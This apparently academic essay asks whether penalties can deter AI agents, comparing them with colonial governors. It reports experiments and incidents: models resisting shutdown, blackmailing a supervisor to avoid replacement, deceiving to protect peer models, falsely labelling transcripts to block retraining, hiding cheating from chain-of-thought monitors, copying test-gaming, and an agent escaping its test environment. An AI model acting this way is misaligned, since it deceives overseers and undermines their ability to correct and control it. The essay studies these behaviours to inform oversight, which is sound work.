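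Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could look for the fault, or it could loosen the error tolerance or remove the check for physically impossible results. Either shortcut would let the simulation finish but hide evidence the scientists need. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk discipline if a colleague found out. People would investigate the agent too, and might change its settings, but that prospect would not have influenced its choice.

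In the condition for deterrence, S, the value of the stake, is therefore zero, and the threat is worth nothing.

This argument holds even when the record of an agent's actions is very full. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, a far more complete account than the Colonial Office ever had of a governor's conduct. DeBardeleben points out that the agent had not abandoned its instructions. It was still looking for solutions to the test, and nothing in that task gave it a reason to avoid a later inquiry. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, in November California sued OpenAI, rather than the agent, over this and other alleged attacks.

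Capable agents predict what will follow from their actions, but DeBardeleben argues that this alone does not make them open to threats, because predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. An agent may predict that a looser setting will hide an error and use that setting anyway because its deployment rewards finishing. Better prediction could even help it find shortcuts whose problems appear later.

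The law already deals with people who have little to lose, such as young children. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how the law divides responsibility between child and parent. This works because a parent can supervise as fast as the child acts, and the child learns from correction. The person responsible for an AI agent cannot watch each act, and a penalty on that person does not reach the agent in time for its next one. The paper concludes that a later sanction has "no demonstrated effect" on what the agent does next, but it does not rule out an effect and leaves the question to experiment.

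Another objection is that nobody relies on career incentives to make an autopilot safe. Society regulates the manufacturer and holds the airline responsible, and it could do the same with AI agents. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but answers that liability determines who pays after a failure, and something else has to prevent the harmful action. An autopilot also has much less discretion than a governor or an AI agent.

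### Training and threats

After an agent misbehaves, its developers may retrain the model behind it. Retraining works differently from a threat of punishment. Developers run the model on many tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, so that low-scoring behaviour becomes less likely. This can work even if the model does not foresee a low score. A threat leaves the weights unchanged, so it works only if the agent has information about a future penalty and chooses differently because of it.

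A home government could train its cadets to be cautious by sending them to a college where cautious answers earned the best marks. They might then become cautious by habit, without ever thinking about recall. If the government instead threatened to recall a governor for starting a war, he might keep the peace until he retired while remaining as warlike as ever.

Penalties in training can be very effective. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation in which competing platforms learned by trial and error what prices to charge. Without a penalty, they reliably learned to keep prices high together. Researchers then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a platform charged more than the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell sharply, almost to zero. But the platforms met this penalty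 repeatedly while they were still learning, so the result does not show whether a finished agent would hold back because of a single penalty it had only read about.

Training may produce a model that takes account of threats, and an agent with a memory may carry a record of an earlier sanction into its next task. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of what deployed agents do. When they do retrain a model, the change comes too late to affect the session that caused the harm.

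Deterrence would still be useful, because training is most dependable in situations like those it covered. A governor who knew he could be recalled could judge what to avoid even in an emergency that no minister had imagined. Similarly, an agent that reliably avoided whatever the law penalised could avoid offences that its developer had not anticipated.

### Penalties without fear

A penalty might work on a system that has no career and feels nothing. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) observes that AI agents are useful because they adapt to obstacles. If old hardware slows a job, an agent moves the processing elsewhere. A fine that uses up a task's budget is another obstacle, and a competent agent will take it into account.

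This is a behaviourist argument, which concerns what the agent does and makes no claim about what it experiences. The three scholars note that even the bacterium *E. coli* changes course as the nutrients and toxins around it change. An agent can respond to a legal penalty without being afraid, but only if the penalty hinders its goal and the agent learns about the penalty while it is working.

I think this answers part of DeBardeleben's case. If an agent's task requires money and a court can take the money away, then predicting the fine affects the agent's choice in much the same way as bearing its cost. But an agent that adapts well to obstacles will also look for ways around a penalty, and evading it may be easier than obeying.

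*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies the argument to an extreme case. An AI system far more intelligent than people gives no weight at all to human welfare. It needs zinc, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, people can either do nothing or pay to impose a sanction. The system will buy the zinc if

E > −P

where E is its payoff from trading and −P is its payoff from stealing and then suffering the sanction. It follows the law because trading is cheaper.

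The result depends on people being willing to punish. If the theft does little harm and punishing it would do them a lot, they will do nothing, and the system can predict this. London had the same trouble with victorious governors, because disgracing them would have harmed London too. The result also depends on the system being too weak to evade the sanction, so it applies to a moderately powerful AI and may fail for a stronger one.

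Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, consider an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The agent cannot deserve blame, and no person has done anything that would justify punishment. The law could weaken its requirement of guilt, which they think would damage a basic principle, or rely on civil and administrative remedies. *Hard AI Crime* points out that such remedies may not apply, and that they deter too little whenever the benefit of the crime exceeds the expected sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore propose using the economics of crime to deter the agent without blaming it. An AI agent could actually weigh the benefit of a crime against the expected sanction, as Becker's model assumes offenders do.

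A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law similarly suggests building an "AI deterrence formula" into the agent's decision-making. Suppose a manipulative trade would earn £200,000, the fine is £300,000, and the chance of detection is 0.5. An agent that multiplies the fine by the chance of detection would make the trade, because the expected fine is only £150,000. A designer could make the agent refuse by having it always count the full £300,000, whereas London could never set a governor's estimate of his chances of being caught.

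Once the designer chooses that number, however, the restraint becomes a form of prevention inside the agent and no longer depends on anyone imposing a penalty later. It also has to work in exactly those cases where the designer's best efforts have failed. The proposal would help if one general disincentive to break the law turned out to be easier to install than a separate rule for each offence, but that is an engineering question outside the economic theory of crime. The Max Planck project would punish only people, namely those who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly.

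### Giving an agent something to lose

The simplest way to create a stake is to require a deposit. Roman slave owners could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the fund limited the owner's liability. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest a digital version, in which an agent would have registered capital or insurance to cover any damage it caused, much like money held in escrow.

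A deposit that an AI agent forfeits for misconduct resembles the bond that Becker and Stigler proposed for law enforcers. An officer who forfeited his bond would lose money he could have spent on himself, but someone else supplies an agent's deposit. Losing it leaves the agent worse off only if the agent had a use for the money, so a fund it is not allowed to spend gives it no reason to be careful. The deposit may still compensate victims and make the person who paid for it more careful.

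Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned about agents with no owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died. They compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is abroad or hiding behind other companies. A court might likewise seize an agent's capital or order its software stopped. The comparison works well for compensation and incapacitation but is less convincing for deterrence, because seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner, and an ownerless agent has no owner to pressure.

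Arbel and colleagues go further and propose the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register would list its human owners. The company would act through a digital key, and the law would treat anything anyone did with that key as the company's act.

The AI manager holding the main key could give other systems limited permissions, such as letting one copy of itself inspect a network and another spend up to $100. If a copy with broad permissions committed fraud, the company would be liable and could not defend itself by claiming that the copy had exceeded its instructions. The manager would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that pursued the same goal, and to check their work.

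An AI agent has something to lose because of what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint. Whatever its goal, an agent needs computing power to run, and usually money as well. An A-corp that pays damages has less of both. One that chooses its managers badly will run out of money and stop operating, so over time the surviving A-corps should be those that behave like a single, sensible agent.

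They think penalizing only the owners would not be enough, for the same reason that the law does not hold only the shop responsible for a shop worker's crimes. The worker knows his own plans and can easily stop himself, while his employer cannot watch him all day.

The A-corp is the most complete of these proposals, but it has gaps. Selection favours companies that keep their money, including those that break the law without getting caught. Selection also depends on companies failing, and each failure may hurt someone. The law would identify an A-corp's acts by its key, but an agent breaking into a stranger's computer has no reason to present its key. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not protect strangers or stop deceptive agents, so they want the law to require registration and punish businesses that fail to check for it.

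Access is easier to take away than property because an operator can revoke it without going to court. Idowu and colleagues list several such sanctions for agents that collude. An operator could close their communication channels, cut them off from shared memory, or withdraw particular tools. A platform could confine an agent to low-value dealings, exclude it for a fixed period, or ban it for good. These measures prevent further harm even if the agent never anticipated them. They may also deter an agent that expects to need the access later. Very harsh sanctions might make an agent avoid legitimate cooperation as well, just as a governor might be too frightened to defend his port.

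### Which agent to punish

A governor was one identifiable person, so the government in London knew whom to recall. With AI agents, someone must first decide which copies, sessions or groups count as one agent, a question known as individuation. Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong.

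In one version of the story, Betty doesn't care about Anna, so punishing Anna doesn't stop Betty from misbehaving. The authorities can deter Betty only by telling the twins apart and punishing Betty herself.

In the other version, each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. She may also give Betty all her money before a court can take it. Telling the twins apart no longer helps, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

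Copies of an AI model could share an interest or compete, depending on their goals. If the goal is that a customer gets a flight to Istanbul, any copy that books the flight achieves it for all of them. But a goal can also refer to the agent that has it. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an agent might similarly act as if it had to be the one that helped the customer. Two copies with goals like this would compete, and punishing one would not deter the other.

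If copies of an AI agent share a goal, adding copies quickly reduces what a penalty can take away. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of completing a task, independently of the others, and the penalty is to shut one copy down. The penalty lowers the chance that at least one copy completes the task from 90% to zero if there is only one copy, from 99% to 90% if there are two, and from 99.9% to 99% if there are three.

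| Copies at work | Chance that the task gets done | Chance after losing one copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points |

Each extra copy cuts the stake to a tenth of what it was. Real copies tend to fail for the same reasons, which makes a spare copy less useful but also makes losing one matter less. If two copies always succeeded or failed together, shutting down one would not reduce the chance of achieving their shared goal. An operator could restore the threat by shutting down every copy that shared the goal, but would have to know which ones did. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet read an agent's goals reliably from its weights.

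An agent might also return under another name. Idowu and colleagues imagine that a platform bans "Model A" and the developer then changes 1% of its parameters and redeploys it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a phoenix company, which a trader sets up to escape the debts of an earlier one. Penalties on people are harder to escape because people can't easily change their bodies or their acquaintances, so Captain Elliot could not have returned to China as somebody else.

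Registrars could make a new identity less useful by recording which agent or operator created each newcomer and by putting newcomers on probation. They could also hold a creator's bad reputation against the agents it creates. These measures would discourage evasion but also burden blameless newcomers, and they would work only if most of the businesses that agents deal with checked the register.

The A-corp avoids much of the puzzle by counting companies rather than agents. A manager can make any number of copies of itself, but they all draw on the same assets, so a fine reduces what every copy can use. A copy that left the company would have no money and would find it hard to buy computing power from a lawful seller. This is a good answer for agents that have to buy what they need, but a poor one for an agent that can break into other people's machines and use them for free.

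### What an agent might lose

An official's career usually met the requirements for deterrence. The candidates for an AI agent's stake meet them to very different degrees.

| Possible loss | Does the stake last until the penalty? | Does the agent's goal depend on it? | Can the agent foresee the loss? | How might it escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Often not | Until the task is done | Yes, if it has the information | Copies carry on |
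| Retraining | The model may, but not the session | Only if it acts to keep its present goals | Sometimes | It hides the fault |
| Retirement of the model | Usually | Doubtful | Yes, but good conduct may not prevent it | Stored weights survive |
| Lost permissions | Yes, in long-running work | Yes, if the work requires them | Yes | It uses another agent's access |
| Reputation | Only with a lasting identity | Only if it needs future partners | Yes, if it can see its score | It takes a new identity |
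| Money | Yes, in a registered company | While it has something to buy | Yes | It moves the money, or does more harm than it can pay for |

Shutdown seems the most severe penalty, but how well it deters an agent depends on when it would happen. Suppose an agent must buy 200 concert tickets by noon, and it breaks the seller's rules to get them. A shutdown at eleven would have stopped it from finishing the task. If the seller complains in the afternoon and the operator shuts the agent down at four, the shutdown doesn't set back the agent's goal, because it already has the tickets. An agent whose goal ends with its task is in the same position as an official who retires before the mail reaches London. A delay of four hours after the deadline removes the threat for this agent, whereas a delay of several years weakened it only slightly for Governor Marsh.

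Retraining could matter to an agent that acts to preserve its goals, since a model with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. But the current session will be over by the time the new version is ready. An agent that took retraining seriously could avoid it by obeying, or by behaving well only when someone was likely to check. Experiments have begun to test which course models take.

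Companies routinely retire models when better ones replace them, however well the old ones behaved, so the prospect of retirement gives a model little reason to behave well. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that act to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues caution that this will reassure an agent only if its weights carry its goals. If the goals belong instead to a conversation or a group of agents, preserving the weights may not matter.

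An agent's permissions are a more promising stake. An agent that manages a warehouse for a year needs to place orders every week, so losing that power in March would hinder it until December. The operator can impose the penalty quickly and adjust it to the offence. The threat is weaker in the last week of the job, and it fails if the agent can get a colleague to place the order.

Of the things an AI agent might lose, reputation is the closest to a governor's career. Platforms could give each agent a trust score and offer the best work to those with high scores. A low score would hurt a business that wanted customers next year, but an agent handling one sale may have no use for future customers, in which case only its owner has a reputation to protect. The score can influence the agent only if its goal extends over many transactions and it cannot start over with a new score.

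Money can survive the end of a session and the replacement of every model in a company, but the penalty can't exceed what the company owns. Suppose an A-corp owns £50,000, and its manager is considering a fraud that would advance its goal by the equivalent of £80,000 but may cost the victims £2 million. Even a certain and immediate judgment could take only £50,000, so the manager goes ahead. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent that harm. An A-corp that is nearly bankrupt has even less to lose, and may gamble as Marsh did after his first attack failed. The owners could also take the money out as dividends, which would leave the AI manager with a smaller stake even if it had done nothing wrong.

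On this comparison, money and permissions are the best candidates for something an AI agent could lose, and they work best for an agent with a long task, a fixed identity and continuing expenses. DeBardeleben is right about an agent that does one short job and keeps no memory of it. For a long-running agent, S may be above zero, depending on how people have set the agent up, but it can still be very small.

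### The danger of giving it something to protect

If a stake does influence an agent, the agent has a reason to protect it from everyone, including its operators. An attempt to recreate punishment would then create a new reason for evasion. DeBardeleben warns that a system built to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority. Qishan, who risked execution, misled his emperor about what he was doing at Canton. Similarly, an agent that loses permissions whenever it reports a mistake has a reason to report fewer.

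Leibo and colleagues hope that sanctions will reform agents, and they connect this with corrigibility, the quality of accepting correction. That makes sense when a penalty is feedback that changes the system. A penalty that the agent foresees can have the opposite effect, because the agent may try to avoid it by hiding the fault.

The best reply is that agents may have a reason to resist shutdown anyway. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it after a shutdown, even if the agent has no money or reputation. So operators cannot remove the danger of resistance just by withholding such assets, and a well-chosen stake might reduce it.

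The A-corp is meant to do this by separating the stake from any particular copy. If an operator shuts down one copy or replaces it with a corrected version, the company keeps its property and contracts, so a copy that pursued the company's goals would lose little by accepting correction. A lawful way to gain resources also makes breaking the law less attractive. Because a registered company would hold the resources, a court could find and confiscate them.

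This reply is strongest when the operator wants to correct one part of the system, and much weaker when the whole company has to close, as it probably would after the worst misconduct. Arbel and colleagues concede that copies might also act to preserve themselves separately from the company, and that their proposal does not fully solve the problem. An agent could also behave well for years while it accumulated resources, then resist once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues expect that other A-corps, which benefit from a stable legal order, would help stop it, but nobody has tested this.

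Designers could punish agents less for admitting errors than for hiding them. Idowu and colleagues suggest a leniency scheme for colluding agents, in which the first to report the collusion escapes punishment and later ones get less relief. A similar scheme might let an agent that reports its own error keep its permissions while people correct the error. That would remove part of the reason to hide mistakes, though an agent that expected never to be caught could still do better by keeping quiet.

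The size of the stake remains a problem. An operator could keep it small and easy to withdraw, such as permission to spend $100. The agent would then have little reason to resist losing it, but it would also have little reason to follow the rules when breaking them was worth more than $100 to its task.

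## How AI models behave when consequences are threatened

An AI agent that stood to lose a permission worth $100 might obey the rules to keep it, ignore the threat, or break the rules more secretly. Researchers have begun to test this by telling models about a consequence and recording how they act. Unlike historians of colonial governors, they can run the same situation hundreds of times and change only one sentence.

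Few of these experiments threatened a model with a penalty for breaking a rule. In most of them, people were about to shut the model down, replace it or retrain it, however well it had behaved. Such an event is unlikely to work as a penalty for a model that does nothing to avoid it. But a model that does try to avoid it may still be hard to deter, because it may resort to deception, as Qishan did.

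### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes its largest study, which covered thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

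The researchers then told the models to comply with any shutdown request. Resistance fell to 2% of runs for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The main rival explanation is that the models were trying to finish their work. The original instructions told them to complete a task and gave no reason for the shutdown, so a model could treat the shutdown script as another obstacle to the task. A team at Google DeepMind tested this by telling three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. The models didn't resist even when the team said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a better one. Every model also complied when the shutdown request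 came after it had submitted its answers. Shutdown seems to have mattered to these models only until they had finished, as it did to the agent buying concert tickets.

One of Palisade's findings suggests that something besides the task may matter. Daily Sabah's *AI systems show signs of ‘will to survive,’ new US study finds* reports that models resisted more often when the researchers told them that they would never run again. The unfinished task alone doesn't easily explain this, because a permanent shutdown interrupts a maths test no more than a temporary one does. Some models may give a little weight to continuing to run, but more weight to a clear instruction. That would explain why a permanent shutdown made a difference in Palisade's tests but not in DeepMind's, where the instructions made the priorities clear. It is also possible that dramatic wording made the situation look more like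 a puzzle to solve.

Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results are much evidence about catastrophic risk. They come from a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and after Palisade clarified the instructions, most of the remaining resistance to shutdown came from one model. This last point also matters for deterrence, because an operator who threatened shutdown would be threatening something that most of the thirteen models did little to avoid.

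### Threats of replacement

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and several colleagues tested 16 models in simulated companies, where the models sometimes blackmailed people or leaked information when they faced replacement. In the scenario that drew the most attention, Anthropic's model Claude could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, one version, Opus 4, did this in up to 96% of runs.

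Most models still resorted to blackmail in a version where the researchers gave them no particular goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities, so an unfinished task cannot fully explain this behaviour. Some models wrote that they distrusted the description of the new system, some that shutting them down must be bad for the company, and some that self-preservation was critical. These statements cannot establish why the models acted as they did, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour.

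The scenario may also have encouraged blackmail. The emails gave the model a deadline, a secret and very few other ways to respond, so it might have treated them as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence that models act to preserve themselves "weakly plausible". The rating describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the behaviour is. None of the 19 studies gave a firm basis for predicting what models would do in real use, and all tested models released by mid-2025.

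Later reruns of the scenarios have given very different results. In *TrustMI* (2026), researchers gave six openly available models an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took a harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five models never did. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B, one of those five, is considerably larger than Qwen. The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to try to change how much they trusted their users. Qwen's rate of harmful actions then ranged from 8% to 92%, although the threat stayed the same.

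*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a smaller rerun of 48 trials. Every model refused to take part in corporate espionage, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while refusing. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. A model trained on discussions of a famous test may recognise it and know the expected answer.

Anthropic has found no blackmail in this test from any Claude model since Haiku 4.5. The change came from better training, which involved no threats. In one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples cut it to 3%. However, training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on a separate assessment. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but still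 misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour also seems to have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. A governor might similarly behave better while an inspector was in port. But the model still refrained from blackmail in the other 93% of runs, so most of the improvement did not depend on those internal signs.

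Some models also protect other models. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would cause another model's shutdown. All seven acted to prevent it, and the researchers recorded methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. Self-preservation can't easily explain this, since the model doing the task was in no danger. It might reflect moral concern, or habits of loyalty learned from human writing. A model that protects its peers would be unreliable at reporting their misconduct, which is a problem for the leniency schemes that Idowu and colleagues propose, because those schemes depend on one agent reporting another.

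### Changing a grade to prevent retraining

The clearest evidence that a stated consequence changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment about retraining. Developers often use one model to judge another's work, and may use its verdicts in training. Lynch and colleagues gave such judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on moral grounds. Some instructions involved causing distress to AI models, and others involved surveillance of citizens. The judge only had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

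In one version, the researchers told the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train this kind of refusal out of future models. It gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. In the reversed version, which used the same transcripts and question, a false "compliant" label would have harmed the behaviour the judge seemed to favour, and its error rate fell to 3.3%. When it was the judge, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases in the first version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% when the researchers left out the sentence about training.

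The judges may have been defending a value, as Elliot thought he was at Canton, and were probably not just trying to preserve themselves. The instructions did not say whether developers would retrain the judge itself or some other model, and many judges wrote that refusing harmful requests was right. The researchers had also chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. In the first version, judges from other companies were wrong much less often, at 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They might have behaved worse if the transcripts had touched on something they were trained to protect.

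A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable labels. When the researchers then let judges decline openly, most Claude judges often did so, but some still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7% of cases for Sonnet 4.6.

These models therefore changed their behavior in response to a consequence that would come long after the session ended. That weakens the argument that an agent can't respond to anything beyond its current task. But the judges responded by falsifying the record that a later reviewer would need. An AI company that uses models to review other models may have the same problem as the reviewers in Lima, whose witnesses had reasons to stay quiet.

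### Penalties that hide misconduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use a second model to monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which such a monitor was good at catching models that passed coding tests by cheating. The researchers then lowered a model's training score whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it.

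The penalty changed what the model wrote more than what it did. That is unsurprising, because the monitor could punish only the cheating it detected. A model could avoid the penalty either by behaving honestly or by hiding its cheating, and hiding it also kept the reward for passing the test. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which concealment appeared even when researchers penalised only the final actions, and carried over to tasks the models had not seen in training.

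Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compare this response to what criminologists call "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders react to a penalty by changing how they offend instead of stopping. A smuggler who hears of new patrols, for example, might switch to a quieter beach. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the comparison as an analogy because the term usually describes people who know about a penalty and adjust to it, whereas training can favour hidden cheating without the model foreseeing anything. They say nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

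They also looked for ordinary deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate a penalty, in 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. They concluded that such deterrence "has no referent in the record". The agents compared different ways of reaching their goals, but the consequences of misconduct fell on developers and victims. This supports DeBardeleben's argument.

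The record of incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it leaves out any agent that held back because it expected a penalty, just as a list of recalled governors leaves out those deterred by the threat of recall. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they had no cases of well-behaved agents for comparison. The incidents do show that whatever penalties these agents could have foreseen were not enough to stop them.

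In one of those cases, the prospect of outside review made the model less candid. After Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a security exercise, Anthropic questioned it. It was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This could reflect fear of consequences or a habit of giving outsiders a more favourable account.

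Lemieux and Abouzeid advise that if developers can penalize an AI agent only by lowering its score in training, they should not base the penalty on the signals they use to detect misconduct, because the model may learn to suppress those signals. Officials in London faced a milder form of this problem because they judged governors largely from the governors' own dispatches. The more severely officials punished what they read, the more reason governors had to write carefully.

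### When agents see another agent's cheating rejected

Penalties can also change the behavior of people who see others punished, as happened with some of Admiral Byng's relatives. Vaid tested whether AI agents that saw a teammate's misconduct rejected would avoid the same misconduct. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were forbidden to use any trick to get past the test and had to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

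When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats reduced cheating by other agents but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 34% of those agents still cheated. That was much lower than 94%, but still far above the rate for agents working alone.

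In another experiment, closer to a public punishment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent "was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Because the line mentioned both the audit and the penalty, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. The agents reading about the penalty also lost nothing by it, whereas Byng's relatives had lost a patron. An agent could have declined to copy the cheat simply because it no longer seemed to be allowed.

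The results support that explanation. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had not seen any cheating. Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that its acceptance showed the method was all right.

A second explanation is that the agents learned how to cheat from the record. Every honest program failed the faulty test, while a teammate's cheat was an example of a program that passed. This would explain why rejecting a cheat did so little to stop it from spreading, because the label discouraged the agents but they could still see what to do from the code next to it. A home government that published a disgraced governor's dispatches similarly risked teaching his methods to the next governor. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

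Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when the record showed that it had. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule but did not threaten a penalty.

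The choice of model affected behavior more than any label did. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Penalties worked much better in the pricing simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe than they did with Vaid's agents. The platforms in the simulation were still learning, and the researchers could see every price, and a high price is hard to disguise. Vaid's agents used a model that had finished training and only read about somebody else's penalty, which is closer to a deployed agent's situation.

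Language models that set prices would be harder to regulate. Idowu and colleagues point out that these models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text. It may then be almost impossible to prove whether they agreed on a high price or each arrived at it separately. Penalizing agreements would give the models a reason to hide them better, and penalizing high prices might punish models that had done nothing wrong.

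### Pleasing the grader

During training, an automated grader scores what a model does. A model can usually score well either by learning to do good work or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

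Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

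| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed whatever it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leaders. The same tendency grew during training across 14 coding tests, where the choices were often as trivial as which quotation marks to use. Behaviour changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone.

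Reminders of honesty and promises can't explain the gap between 87% and 9%, because both sets of documents contained them. Højmark and colleagues think the reminders probably had some effect, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before. A more serious limit is that these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the public never used them.

The late version of o3 resembles an official, or a manager in Holmstrom's model, who works to impress whoever decides his next post. Working to impress that person has the same weakness in each case, because he may want something different from the institution he represents.

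The comparison fails in one important respect, because an official pleases his superiors to get something he will enjoy later, such as a larger colony or a pension, while a model may seek a high score only because training made that behaviour more likely. Such a model need not expect any later benefit. Højmark and colleagues distinguish it from a model that pleases its grader to achieve another aim, such as avoiding modification. The second kind would be much more like an ambitious official, but their test cannot distinguish between the two.

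The 9% is as interesting for deterrence as the 87%, because a model that believed its grader rewarded honesty nearly always kept its promise. The expectation of approval could therefore restrain a model, but only while it believed that a grader was present and would notice what it did. A colonial official knew that somebody in London would eventually read his dispatches, but a model that concluded nobody was scoring it would lose its reason to behave well. A model that faced a careless grader might aim for work that merely looked right.

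### What a test of deterrence would need

The experiments partly support Arbel and colleagues' behaviourist argument, since some models clearly change their behaviour when a consequence changes. They offer much less support for the conclusion that a sanction will make competent agents refrain from harm, because models facing an unwelcome consequence also disabled a shutdown script, falsified a grade and stopped writing down their intentions.

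None of these experiments gave an agent something lasting to lose, tied the loss to a particular offence, and then checked for hidden offences as well as visible ones. Such a test would not be hard to design. An agent could run a warehouse for a year and need approval for any order over $500, a limit it could evade by splitting a large order in two. Researchers could warn some copies of the agent that they would lose their ordering rights for a month if they evaded the limit, and tell some of these copies that auditors would check every order and others that auditors would check one in ten. They would give another group only a reminder of the rule. The researchers would then check every order themselves rather than rely on the agents' reports.

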